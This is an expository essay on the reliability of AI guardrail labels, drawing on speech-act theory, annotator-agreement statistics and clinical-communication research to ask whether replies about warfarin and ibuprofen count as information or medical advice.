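# Speech Acts, Safety Categories and the Reliability of Guardrail Labels

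## How guardrail labels are made, and what a speech act is

A guardrail classifier is a model that labels the prompts people send to an AI system, or the system's replies, as safe or unsafe. It often adds a category, such as hate speech, self-harm or medical advice. The system around it can then block the text, attach a warning or pass the case to a person. Each category has a policy text, the written definition that annotators and classifiers have to apply.

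Some definitions need little interpretation. Anyone who can recognise a credit card number can tell whether a reply contains one. Medical advice takes more interpretation because the category depends on what a speaker does with the words. A pharmacology textbook and a family doctor may convey the same fact about a drug, but only the doctor is advising someone. Informing, advising, ordering and threatening are examples of what philosophers and linguists call speech acts.

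Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a headache and asks a chatbot about ibuprofen. Here are three possible replies:

- Reply A: "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin."
- Reply B: "People on warfarin are usually told to use paracetamol."
- Reply C: "Don't take it. Use paracetamol."

According to the NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, people on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it, because it makes bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain, though more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days may also slow clotting. All three replies leave something out, and Reply C omits the doctor's exception altogether, but a sensible user would get nearly the same guidance from any of them. The replies differ in that Reply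 A states a fact, Reply B reports a common practice and Reply C tells the user what to do. Whether a guardrail should label any of them "medical advice" depends on a series of decisions that begins long before the user types anything.

### From policy text to benchmark score

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA built a dataset of 34,248 samples of conversation between people and language models. Its definition of medical advice prohibits "personalized medical advice or diagnosis" and permits general information about conditions, treatments and medications. Reply A looks like general information. Reply C is harder to place. It speaks to one user about that user's own headache, which sounds personal, but the same words would suit almost anyone on warfarin, and the NHS page uses the imperative to address the whole public. The definition comes with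 sample violations, one of which begins "If you have a headache, just take some ibuprofen and lie down" and then sneers at the idea of seeing a doctor. A reader cannot easily tell whether the imperative or the sneer makes it a violation. So labeling involves a judgment about meaning from the start, when somebody chooses the words "personalized" and "general" for others to apply.

Annotators then decide what each particular utterance does. The NVIDIA team had twelve, four with a background in engineering and eight in creative writing, and collected at least three labels for each item. Their instructions told them to judge the whole context instead of single words and to ask what the speaker intends, which is not much help when the speaker is a chatbot. If the context did not settle the matter, they could choose "Needs Caution". They never applied the definition of medical advice quoted above,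 which the team wrote to test whether a finished guard could handle a category absent from its training. They worked from twelve core categories and an "Other" box, whose contents the team later sorted into nine finer categories, including "Unauthorized Advice". An annotator who disliked Reply C would therefore have had to notice the problem without a definition of advice.

Models now do much of the labeling. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 32,460 items to three commercial models from different companies and accepted a label only where all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which they did for 20,133 items. Human adjudicators assigned final labels to the other 12,327, or 38%. The procedure is careful, but no person reviews a reading that all three models share, and an adjudicated label doesn't show that the models disagreed.

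Aggregation turns several labels into one, which the NVIDIA team did by majority vote. Of the 29,048 items that people had labelled, 15,012 were unsafe, 10,196 safe and 3,840 "Needs Caution". For training, the team counted "Needs Caution" as safe, which makes the guard permissive; they note that a developer who wants a defensive guard can count it as unsafe. A product decision therefore set the final label for about 13% of the items. The annotators had also voted on whole conversations. If the majority voted a conversation unsafe, the pipeline automatically labelled the user's prompt unsafe, while a jury of three language models judged the reply separately. If annotators had objected to Reply C, the pipeline would therefore have labelled the user's innocent question about ibuprofen unsafe too.

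Training adds no new judgment about meaning, but it teaches the guard to output only "safe" or "unsafe" and treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. The choice of labeller made a large difference in one of the team's own comparisons. When they trained on the conversation-level votes alone, their guard scored 0.51 and 0.52 on two outside tests of replies; with the jury's labels for the same replies, it scored 0.75 and 0.79. The main reason is that a conversation can be unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the reply is a polite refusal. Some newer guards also interpret policy text after training. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that receives the active policy with each request, so an operator can narrow, widen or add rules. A model then has to interpret the word "personalized" every time the guard runs.

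Turning a guard's score into a decision requires a threshold. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that take the policy in their prompt, includes an output format with a risk score from 0 to 100. For one of the guards it evaluates, *CourtGuard* (2026) applies a fixed rule that a score above 2 means an attacker has talked the model out of its safety rules. A guard that only writes "safe" or "unsafe" also has an implicit threshold, which applies to the probabilities it gives the two words. Operators choose the threshold mostly by judging how bad missed harms are compared with needless blocks. The choice matters most for replies like B, which a well-calibrated guard would score somewhere near the middle.

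The last step is the benchmark. Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that the test labels also mark unsafe) with recall (the share of the unsafe items that the guard flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score measures how well the guard's labels match the test labels, which have normally come through the same steps as the training labels. Information about what the labels mean is also lost when guards with different categories are compared on one scale. *UniGuard* (2026) follows a common practice and maps every guard's labels onto safe and unsafe, so a guard that flags Reply C as a threat scores as well as one that flags it as advice. Specific categories are harder to get right. Mo and colleagues' best system reached 89% accuracy on safe against unsafe and an F1 of 72% on the categories of the unsafe items, though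 part of that gap arises because there are fifteen categories and an item may belong to several. For medical advice, Ghosh and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94 for two versions of their guard. They generated those test items synthetically, some to break the definition and some to comply with it, and items written to fall on one side of a line probably include few like Reply B.

### Words, force and effect

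The terms for how the three replies differ come from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. *How To Do Things with Words*, the published version of his 1955 Harvard lectures, distinguishes three acts that a speaker normally performs at once. The locutionary act is uttering certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as informing, warning or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as convincing, alarming or stopping someone. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "You can't do that". The locutionary act is saying those words with that meaning, the illocutionary act is protesting, and the perlocutionary act, if the protest works, is bringing the other person to his senses.

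In Reply C, the locution is a pair of short sentences in which "it" refers to ibuprofen. The illocution is some sort of telling or advising (the next section separates the kinds). If the user puts the packet back in the cupboard, that is a perlocutionary effect. If the user swallows two tablets anyway, that effect does not occur, but the chatbot has still told the user not to take them.

Austin called the illocutionary side of an utterance its force, to distinguish it from its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Harris and McKinney, in *Speech-Act Theory*, use "You can't park your car there", which may describe the local bylaws or give an order. Different sentences can also share a content but differ in force, as "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!"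 and "The door is shut" do. The philosopher John Searle wrote this as F(p), a force F applied to a propositional content p. In that notation, the warfarin replies have overlapping contents but different Fs, and a guard that has learned only to spot drug names and symptoms has learned something about p but not about F.

In 1964, L. Jonathan Cohen argued that a notion of force separate from meaning is unnecessary, because the meaning of "I promise to read that novel" already makes it a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a sleep-talker can utter such a sentence without promising anything. This reply seems right. Uttering a sentence is not enough to make a promise or give advice.

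Austin listed requirements for performing a speech act properly, which later writers call felicity conditions. There must be an accepted procedure for the act, the people and the occasion must suit it, and the participants must carry it out correctly and completely. Where the act calls for certain thoughts or intentions, the participants must have them and behave accordingly afterwards. If the procedure, the people or the execution is wrong, the act misfires, meaning it is not performed. For example, a passer-by who smashes a bottle on a ship's bow and announces a name has not named the ship. If only the sincerity or the follow-through is missing, the act takes place but is an abuse, as when someone makes a promise they don't intend to keep. Austin added that the hearer must grasp both the meaning and the force of the words, which he called securing uptake. A warning fails, for instance,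 if nobody hears it or everybody takes it for a joke.

Such conditions show how the same sentence can have a different force in a different setting. Jerrold Sadock's *Speech Acts* sets out Searle's analysis, in which a warning concerns an event that is against the hearer's interest and is not obviously going to happen anyway. Reply A fits that description when the hearer has a headache and a packet of ibuprofen. The same sentence printed in a textbook is not a warning to anyone in particular. Sadock also points out that the classification can be unclear. When someone says that a bull is about to charge, one may call the utterance an act of warning or an assertion that happens to alarm the hearer. Threats are also awkward, because they fail Austin's rough test for an illocution, which was whether the speaker could make it explicit with a formula such as "I warn you that". Nobody threatens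 a student by saying "I threaten you with a failing grade".

An annotator has the text and usually no record of what happened next. Austin thought that a judge who heard what was said should be able to tell the locution and the illocution from it, but not the perlocution. On that view, annotators can reasonably label force but should be wary of labelling effects. But Austin conceded in a footnote that people may agree on the words, their senses and what they refer to, "and yet still disagree" whether they amounted to an order, a threat, advice or a warning. In the same footnote, he saw just as much room for dispute about locutions, such as what somebody really meant or whom they had in mind. He thought disputes about force were easier to prevent because speakers can use explicit formulas such as "I advise you to", though chatbots seldom use them.

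### Measuring agreement

To find out how often annotators disagree in practice, researchers have several people label the same items independently and compare the results. The plainest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people who label at random will sometimes agree. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

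κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but handed the labels out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what chance would give, and negative for anything worse. Imagine that two annotators label two batches of 100 replies for medical advice:

| | Balanced batch | Skewed batch |
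|---|---|---|
| Both say "advice" | 45 | 2 |
| Only annotator 1 says "advice" | 5 | 5 |
| Only annotator 2 says "advice" | 5 | 5 |
| Neither says "advice" | 45 | 88 |
| Percent agreement (pₒ) | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance (pₑ) | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the balanced batch, each annotator says "advice" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. In the skewed batch, each says "advice" for only 7 replies in 100. Chance agreement rises to 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree by chance. Chance would produce fifty disagreements in the balanced batch but only about thirteen in the skewed one, so the same ten disagreements lower kappa much more in the skewed batch.

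The low kappa is informative for guardrails because the annotators agreed on only two of the twelve replies that at least one of them flagged in the skewed batch. Some statisticians still regard the low figure as a defect of kappa, since the annotators disagreed on exactly ten replies in each batch. Harmful content is rare in ordinary traffic, so if a team reports only percent agreement, its labels can look reliable even when its annotators hardly agree on what a violation is. Knowing which measure a team used also helps, but Ghosh and colleagues report agreement of approximately 74% without naming one.

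Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators, to any fixed number of labels per item. The labels need not come from the same people for each item. Fleiss' kappa takes the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item, averages it over all items, and corrects for chance using the overall frequency of each label. With three annotators, this share is 1 for a unanimous item and one third for a two-to-one split, since only one of the three pairs agrees. A majority vote gives each item a single label and discards this difference.

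Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. It copes with missing labels and varying numbers of annotators, and it lets researchers count some disagreements as worse than others. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, a clash between 3 and 4 can cost less than a clash between 0 and 4. None of these measures, though, can tell a careless annotator from a reply that really does admit two readings.

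### An argument in five premises

If Austin's footnote is right, the usual way of making guardrail labels discards something it ought to keep. The argument runs as follows.

1. Some safety categories turn on illocutionary force. Whether a reply is medical advice, or a message a threat, depends on what the speaker does in uttering it.
2. Force sometimes has no single right answer, even among people who agree on the words and know the setting.
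3. Competent annotators who apply the same policy text therefore split on some items.
4. These splits limit how well a classifier can learn the category, and how far anyone can trust its measured accuracy.
5. Keeping the splits in the data, instead of voting them away, helps with both problems.

If the premises hold, developers should stop treating the majority label as the whole truth about such items. But each premise can fail separately. A policy writer could reject the first by defining medical advice through content alone, for example as any reply that names a drug and a condition it affects, though this definition would flag Reply A along with Reply C. Splits among annotators do not establish the second premise, because fatigue and vague instructions also produce splits. The fourth depends on how many items people really contest. If there are only a few, better training for annotators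 may be worth more than a new theory of labels. The fifth is difficult to apply in practice. Even if a guard can output an estimate that annotators divide almost evenly over Reply B, the system around it still has to show the user the reply or hold it back.

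## Informing, recommending and instructing

A policy that permits medical information but prohibits medical advice depends on annotators being able to tell informing from advising. Usually they can. It is easy, for example, to distinguish a leaflet on blood clotting from a doctor saying "I'd stop taking those if I were you". The difficult replies do some of both, and simpler ways of getting people to act, such as asking and ordering, help explain why.

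### Directives

John Searle sorted speech acts into five classes in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). Two of these are assertives, which commit the speaker to something being the case, and directives, which are attempts to get the hearer to do something. A directive may be modest, as in suggesting, or fierce, as in insisting.

Searle separated these classes partly by direction of fit. With an assertive, the words are supposed to match the world, while with a directive, the hearer is supposed to make the world match the words. He illustrated this with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his trolley. The two lists may end up identical, but mistakes are corrected differently. If the man picks up butter and the detective writes "margarine", the detective must correct his list.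 If the man picks up butter when his own list has "margarine" on it, he must swap the butter for margarine. Reply A, "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin", would be false if ibuprofen had no such effect. Reply C, "Don't take it. Use paracetamol", is neither true nor false, but the user can follow it or not.

In an earlier book, also called *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle had set out the conditions under which an utterance counts as a request or as advice:

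| Condition | Request | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A future act of the hearer | A future act of the hearer |
| Background | The hearer can do it and would not obviously do it anyway | The speaker has reason to think it will benefit the hearer, who would not obviously do it anyway |
| Sincerity | The speaker wants the hearer to do it | The speaker believes it will benefit the hearer |
| What the utterance counts as | An attempt to get the hearer to do it | An undertaking that it is in the hearer's best interest |

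An order has the same conditions as a request, except that the speaker must also have authority over the hearer.

Someone who makes a sincere request wants the thing done. A pharmacist who believes her advice can give it sincerely without minding whether the customer takes it. Searle therefore denied that advising is a kind of requesting, and thought it closer to telling people what is best for them. So advice can be mistaken in a way that requests can't. If paracetamol is bad for this user, Reply C was bad advice, even if the user followed it exactly. The reply rests on a false belief about what would do the user good, although its words are neither true nor false.

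Searle at first treated advice separately, but in the 1975 paper he listed "advise" among the verbs for directives. He also noticed that the verb takes two constructions. One can advise a guest to leave or advise passengers that their train is late, and only the advice to leave is a directive. In everyday English, "advice" covers both, so annotators cannot tell from a category name such as "medical advice" which sense the policy writer meant.

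Kent Bach and Robert Harnish defined directives more loosely in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), and advice fits their scheme more neatly. In it, a speaker who issues a directive expresses an attitude towards something the hearer might do, and intends the hearer to treat the utterance, or the attitude, as a reason for doing it. That reason differs between kinds of directive. For a request, it is the speaker's desire. For a "requirement", such as an order, it is the utterance itself, backed by the speaker's authority. For an "advisory", which includes advising, recommending, suggesting and warning, it is the speaker's belief that the hearer has good reason to act.

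On this view, Reply A differs from advice because it gives the user a fact and leaves them to work out what to do about it, whereas an adviser has already worked that out and invites the hearer to rely on the conclusion. The difference is slight with warfarin and ibuprofen, because the user can work out what to do in about a second. It would be much larger if the chatbot had replied with a table of drug interactions.

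Bach and Harnish's scheme is more convenient for sorting replies, as long as one remembers why Searle hesitated. Someone who recommends an action, or advises it in the directive sense, presents it as good for the hearer and leaves them to decide. Someone who instructs presents the decision as already made. Someone who only informs presents something as true.

### How an imperative can be advice

Grammar alone doesn't reliably identify instructions. English uses the imperative for commands, and Reply C consists of two imperatives, but people also use the form for recipes, invitations ("Have another biscuit"), good wishes ("Get well soon") and, very often, advice. Linguists disagree about how one form can have all these uses.

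Magdalena Kaufmann argues in *Interpreting Imperatives* (2012) that an imperative contains a hidden word much like "should", so "Use paracetamol" means roughly "You should use paracetamol". What a person should do always depends on some standard, which the context supplies. When a sergeant shouts "Get down", the standard is what the sergeant commands. When a pharmacist says "Use paracetamol", the standard is the customer's own aim of getting rid of the headache without bleeding. Kaufmann has to explain why a hearer can answer "You should use paracetamol" with "That's not true", but can't sensibly answer "Use paracetamol" that way. She argues that people use imperatives only when the hearer faces a decision and the speaker counts as an authority on it. The hidden "should" then guides the decision rather than stating a fact that the hearer could dispute.

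In work published in 2004 and 2007, Paul Portner explained imperatives without the hidden word, by comparing them with statements. When people accept a statement, they add it to what they all take for granted. When someone utters an imperative, the participants add an action to the hearer's "to-do list", and they then judge how reasonably the hearer behaves partly by what is on the list. Orders and advice go on different parts of the list, orders because of the speaker's authority and advice because of the hearer's interests.

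In *Imperatives: Meaning and Illocutionary Force* (2012), Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer propose that by uttering an imperative, a speaker publicly commits to preferring that the hearer do the thing, and has to act consistently with that preference. If the speaker also has authority, the hearer acquires an obligation. Advice is difficult for this account because a stranger who says "Take the A train" to somebody looking for Harlem may not care where that person ends up. Condoravdi and Lauer answer that a cooperative speaker with no stake in the matter adopts the hearer's goals for the occasion. Their account has some support, since "You should take the A train, but I don't want you to" makes sense, whereas "Take the A train, but I don't want you to" is very odd.

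These accounts disagree about what the imperative means, but under none of them is the form alone enough to make an utterance an order. Hearers tell orders from advice by considering the speaker's authority and whose aims the action would serve. An annotator who labels Reply C a command merely because it is grammatically imperative is therefore using a rule that English speakers don't follow. A chatbot has no authority over its users, so the natural reading of Reply C is blunt advice.

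### Three questions for an annotator

Annotators with thousands of replies to label will not work through Searle's conditions for each one. They can draw most of the same distinctions by asking who benefits from the action, who decides whether to do it, and what the speaker is responsible for if it goes badly.

| | Informing | Recommending | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Nobody in particular | The hearer | The hearer, the speaker or somebody else |
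| Who decides? | The question may not arise | The hearer | The speaker |
| What does the speaker answer for? | The statement being true | The action being good for this hearer | The action, and the right to demand it |
| A natural complaint | "That's false" | "That was bad advice" | "You can't tell me what to do" |

Asking who benefits distinguishes requests from the other acts. When a pharmacy's chatbot asks for a prescription number, for example, the number is mainly for the pharmacy's use. The question does little to separate recommending from instructing, because an instruction can also be for the hearer's good, as when a nurse tells a patient to hold still. Asking who decides does separate them, at least in principle. The third question is the most useful for telling information from advice, because it shows what the adviser needed to know. To take responsibility for the truth of Reply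 A, a speaker needs to know about two drugs, while Reply C also requires knowing something about the person with the headache.

### How doctors recommend

Medical consultations are a fair test of these questions because the patient has come for advice and the doctor is entitled to give it. In *Treatment Recommendations as Actions*, Stivers, Heritage and colleagues (2017) studied recordings of primary care visits in southern California and England. They identified 697 cases in which a doctor recommended a new medication, excluding repeats, changes of dose and questions about whether the patient had tried something. They sorted these recommendations into five types of action, mainly by who the doctor suggested had initiated the recommendation and who would decide on it.

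| Action | Example | Who starts it | Who decides | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouncement | "I'm going to start you on Bactrim" | Doctor | Doctor | 65% | 29% |
| Suggestion | "You could try Claritin for that" | Doctor | Patient | 21% | 24% |
| Proposal | "Why don't we put you on the plain Allegra" | Doctor | Both | 4% | 16% |
| Offer | "Would you like me to give you a stronger pain killer" | Patient | Patient | 5% | 15% |
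| Assertion | "Muscle relaxants are a very good choice in this type of pain" | Left implicit | Left implicit | 5% | 16% |

The percentages fit 304 American and 393 British recommendations, although the paper's account of its methods gives those two totals the other way round.

By the definitions above, a pronouncement has the wording of an instruction, and a suggestion is the standard form of recommendation. American doctors therefore worded nearly two thirds of their recommendations as instructions, as though the matter were settled, while British doctors did so for fewer than a third. Doctors in both countries were more likely to use pronouncements for acute illness, prescription drugs and drugs against infection. The gap between the countries remained when Stivers and colleagues controlled for these factors. They suggest several explanations without choosing among them. American patients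 may be readier to accept prescriptions, British medical training may put more weight on shared decisions, or the British doctors may have faced more uncertain cases.

Stivers and colleagues do not report how often two coders working separately chose the same action. This matters because some of the distinctions are subtle. For example, they count "I think we need to give you an anti inflammation agent" as a pronouncement and "We can give you some of that to try" as a proposal. Even a good deal of random miscoding would not account for a gap of 36 percentage points. A systematic difference in coding could more easily do so, for instance if coders took British politeness for a real willingness to let the patient choose.

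The patients' reactions complicate the question of who decides, because patients were no more likely to respond to a suggestion or an offer than to a pronouncement. When a doctor told a patient with anaemia "I'll start you on treatment with iron", she answered at once with "Right. Okay", as though he had asked for her agreement. Earlier research by Stivers found that when patients or parents don't accept a recommendation, doctors usually restate, justify or change it until they do. Patients resisted 11% of pronouncements and 13% of suggestions, compared with 30% of proposals and 30% of offers. Confident wording may discourage resistance, or doctors may use pronouncements when they expect none. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

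A doctor may therefore speak as if the decision were made, while both people in the room know that the patient can refuse. Who decides depends on whether one goes by the wording or the situation, and Stivers and colleagues went by the wording. A chatbot can word a reply as firmly as any doctor, but the decision is entirely the user's, because the chatbot has no prescription to withhold and no means of enforcing anything.

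### Information that works as a recommendation

Assertions come closest to the difficulty that guardrail annotators face. In an assertion, the doctor says something general about a treatment without telling the patient to take it. Stivers and colleagues counted such remarks as recommendations because patients responded to them in 78% of cases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the figure includes bare acknowledgements. Patients plainly accepted the treatment after only 16% of assertions, compared with 33% for the other four actions together. A patient who says "mm" on hearing that a drug exists may have taken the remark as a recommendation, or may only be showing that she is listening.

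*Deferring the Decision Point* (Toerien, 2017), by a member of the same team, examined recordings of 224 neurology consultations at two British centres. Of the 50 recommendations that met the project's criteria, 24 (48%) were assertions, about three times the share in British primary care. Patients almost never treated these assertions as recommendations at first. They nodded, said "right" or said nothing, even those who went on to accept the drug quite readily.

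She traces the ambiguity to how neurologists phrase these sentences. One told a patient with multiple sclerosis that "the steroids can be helpful in terms of an acute relapse". On its face this is general knowledge, since he neither presented it as his own opinion nor mentioned the patient. But he had already told the patient that he seemed to be having an acute relapse, so the statement fits the patient's case exactly and favours the treatment. The patient can respond to the information the doctor stated or to the recommendation he implied.

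In another consultation, a neurologist remarked that certain drugs can help with fatigue. The patient, who had taken time off work because of her fatigue, said only "Mhm". He explained how fatigue works in multiple sclerosis, and she responded in the same way. Then he asked whether a drug would interest her, and she said yes. He named one, described its side effects, told her that it works for about fifty to sixty per cent of people and added that he thought it worth trying. She accepted only after hearing this. It is hard to identify the sentence where informing became recommending. An annotator who saw only the neurologist's first remark would probably label it information, while one who saw the whole conversation might label the same remark the start of a recommendation.

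Toerien found that when neurologists raised a treatment themselves and named it, or its type, as a single option, they went on to recommend it outright. When they spoke vaguely of "medications" or "certain drugs", they went on to ask what the patient wanted. She suggests that assertions lie on a scale from nearly pure information to nearly a recommendation, and that naming the drug moves a remark closer to a recommendation. She notes that the named group contains just four cases, so this is only a lead to follow up. In one of the four, the neurologist said that "generally the treatment for that" is a beta blocker, a kind of blood pressure drug, and the patient objected that he was already taking simvastatin, which is for cholesterol. The patient had heard a general remark as a recommendation to him personally. The neurologist did not say that he had only been speaking generally, but corrected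 the patient about simvastatin and proposed a change of tablets.

Unlike the neurologists, who could recommend whenever they liked, helpline staff are often not free to recommend, but callers still ask them for advice. *Advising without personalising* (Antaki and Bloch, 2020) examines calls to the helpline of Parkinson's UK, a charity for people with Parkinson's disease. The call-takers have to give callers some help without going beyond their own competence. They did this by suggesting actions only in heavily impersonal or conditional terms, and by limiting how far they tailored the advice to the caller's circumstances. English phrases such as "some people find" and "it might be worth asking" serve this purpose.

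Antaki and Bloch still rightly call the result advising, since a caller who describes a problem and hears what people in that position generally do has learned what the call-taker thinks would be sensible. This is a problem for any policy that relies on the word "personalized", as the definition of medical advice by Ghosh and colleagues does. Staff who may not give medical advice have found that impersonal wording lets them guide callers while staying within their remit. A chatbot that imitates them will satisfy the same sort of rule and may guide its users just as effectively. Impersonal wording does change what the speaker is responsible for, because a call-taker who avoids tailoring the advice has not promised that it suits this caller, and a caller who notices the hedging has been warned to check.

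### Coding by form

Researchers who study counselling have had to turn such distinctions into rules that coders can apply quickly. They are especially interested in motivational interviewing, in which therapists try to draw out clients' own reasons for change, so it matters how often therapists give advice or orders. In the *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE) Coder's Manual*, Martin, Moyers and colleagues tell coders to give each utterance exactly one code and to rely heavily on its wording. "You should avoid drinking when you feel down" counts as "advise". "Don't drink when you feel down" counts as "direct" because it is imperative, and statements with "you must" or "you have to" also count as "direct". "You could ask your friends not to bring drugs" is advice, but "Could you ask your friends not to bring drugs?" is a question.

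Under the coding rules, if a therapist gives information and makes no direct suggestion, coders should not infer that the therapist meant it as advice. Toerien's patient made that inference about the beta blocker. Coders should also ignore whether the information is true, so "Whiskey does not harm the liver" counts as "general information".

These rules make coding more consistent but somewhat less accurate. Coders must count an imperative as directive even when any client would hear it as kindly advice, and a therapist who advises by implication can do so repeatedly without receiving an "advise" code. Martin and colleagues still relied on context in some cases. Their manual lists "you should" under both codes. Coders treat it as advice by default, but as a direction if the therapist clearly means an order, as in "You should go now" during a heated dispute.

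Lord, Can and colleagues (2015), in *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity*, tested how consistently people apply a related manual, on which the MI-SCOPE draws. Three students with no background in counselling trained for nine weeks and then coded the same 31 sessions. Kappa over all the codes together was between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on how the researchers dealt with disagreements about where an utterance begins and ends, which is good by the usual conventions. When the coders returned to sessions they had coded earlier, their agreement with themselves was only a little better, at 0.77 to 0.83. So a large part of the disagreement arises because the same person hears a sentence or applies a rule differently months later, rather than because people have different views about language.

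The overall figure also overstates agreement on the rarer codes, including warnings and confrontations, on which the coders agreed poorly. Session totals can hide such disagreement. For clients' commitments to change, agreement was 0.44 on how many there were in each session but 0.01 on which remarks they were. The coders were finding roughly similar numbers of commitments in different remarks. A company that compares only the weekly number of replies flagged by its guard and by its reviewers could likewise miss that the two are flagging different replies.

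### "Must", "should" and "may"

Wordings that range from informing to instructing differ in how strongly they direct the reader, and clinical guideline writers have tried to fix the strength of each. Linguists call this vocabulary deontic, meaning that it concerns obligation and permission. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) produces guidelines for the NHS. Its guidance *Writing recommendations* tells writers to begin with a verb, usually "offer" where the evidence is strong and "consider" where it is less certain, and to leave out background information unless the change in practice is so big that professionals need to know why first.

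Stivers and colleagues regard an offer in a consultation as the weakest way to endorse a treatment, since the doctor makes everything depend on what the patient wants. In a NICE guideline, "offer" signals strong evidence, so a reader familiar with their work could easily misread it. The guideline is addressed to the clinician, who ought to make the offer, and the patient remains free to turn it down. The same sentence can therefore be close to an instruction for one reader and give another a choice.

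Readers do not always understand how strongly a writer meant a recommendation. Edwin Lomotan and colleagues (2010), in *How "Should" We Write Guideline Recommendations?*, surveyed readers about how much obligation various deontic terms convey. "Must" conveyed the most and "may" much less, with "should" in between. Readers largely agreed about "must" but agreed less about terms in the middle of the scale, where most advice belongs.

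In *Evidence-informed language*, Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) then surveyed 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They asked what each respondent would do in response to four recommendations: a strong and a weak one in favour of a treatment, and a strong and a weak one against it.

| Recommendation | Follow it for every eligible patient | Depart from a blanket rule for selected patients | Only consider treatment |
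|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in favour | 87.3% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| Weak, in favour | 8.6% | 47.2% | 44.1% |
| Weak, against | 40.4% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| Strong, against | 88.6% | 3.0% | 8.4% |

"Follow it" here means treating everyone when the recommendation is in favour and no one when it is against. Respondents also estimated how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat. The mean was 88 (standard deviation 14) for the strong recommendation in favour. For the weak one it was 46 (standard deviation 25), and about a quarter of the respondents felt unable to give a number. Trained readers knew that a weak recommendation was weaker but did not agree on what to do about it. They also treated a weak recommendation against treatment as far more binding than a weak one in favour.

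The study was limited because it was an online survey of volunteers, who saw the recommendations in a fixed order that may have sharpened the contrast and reported their intentions about imaginary patients. Still, doctors regularly read guidelines at work, and an annotator at an AI company is unlikely to interpret "should consider" more consistently than they do.

Griebenow and colleagues also tested different wordings of plain information. They compared "Treatment with drug X causes improved life expectancy" with versions using "could improve" and "is associated with", both meant to signal weaker evidence. Most readers (87.3%) took "could improve" as weaker than "causes", but only 48.5% took "is associated with" that way, although some medical editors had proposed it for that purpose. A sentence that only informs can therefore give some readers much more reason to act than it gives others.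 "Raises the risk", in Reply A, is among the firmer wordings.

### The three warfarin replies

In the example, a user who takes warfarin has a headache and has asked a chatbot about ibuprofen. Reply B, "People on warfarin are usually told to use paracetamol", reports a common practice. The answers to the three questions, with the codes from the two systems above, are as follows.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
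|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | The user | The user | The user |
| Who decides, by the wording? | Left open | Left open | The chatbot |
| Who decides in fact? | The user | The user | The user |
| What does the speaker answer for? | The risk being real | The practice being usual | The action being right for the user |
| Nearest of Stivers and colleagues' actions | Assertion | Assertion | Pronouncement |
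| Martin and colleagues' code | General information | General information | Direct |

Reply C is a recommendation worded as an instruction. The wording leaves the user no choice, which is why Stivers and colleagues treated a doctor's "take something for the pain" as part of a pronouncement. But the user asked, the action is for the user's good, and the chatbot can't insist, so it is advice by Kaufmann's account and by Condoravdi and Lauer's. The two descriptions conflict only if "who decides?" must have a single answer. The conflict hardly matters for a category called "medical advice", since most policy writers would want to include both recommendations and instructions, but it would matter a great deal for a rule against ordering users about. Reply C is also the most open to complaint. The NHS makes an exception where a doctor has agreed to ibuprofen, and a user with that agreement could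 fairly object to "Don't take it", while Reply A would still be true.

Reply A counts as information by its wording, by what the speaker is responsible for and by Martin and colleagues' rule against inferring advice. The conversation around it supports reading it as advice. The user is holding a packet of ibuprofen and has asked about the drug, and the reply mentions a danger in taking it. Stivers and colleagues described assertions about a treatment's benefits, but the same inference applies to this assertion about a harm. Most people would say the chatbot had warned the user, which puts the reply among Bach and Harnish's advisories.

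The tests conflict most over Reply B. It is closer to a recommendation than Reply A because it names a drug to take, not just one to avoid, and it strongly resembles the neurologist's "generally the treatment for that", which the patient took as meant for him. But the speaker takes on less responsibility. Suppose a user with serious liver disease, which can make paracetamol dangerous, takes it because of Reply B. The company could truthfully say that the chatbot had only described what people on warfarin are usually told. The user could reply, also truthfully, that nobody answers a question about a headache with a fact about other people unless they mean it to be useful. Annotators can therefore read the sentence correctly and still label it differently. Those who care most about what the chatbot committed itself to will label it information, and those who care most about what the user would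 do next will label it advice.

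## Who settles what an utterance does

Suppose one annotator labels Reply B as information and another labels it as advice. Whether either is mistaken depends on what gives an utterance its force. Different philosophers have attributed this force to the speaker's intention, convention, the hearer's reaction, or an agreement between speaker and hearer.

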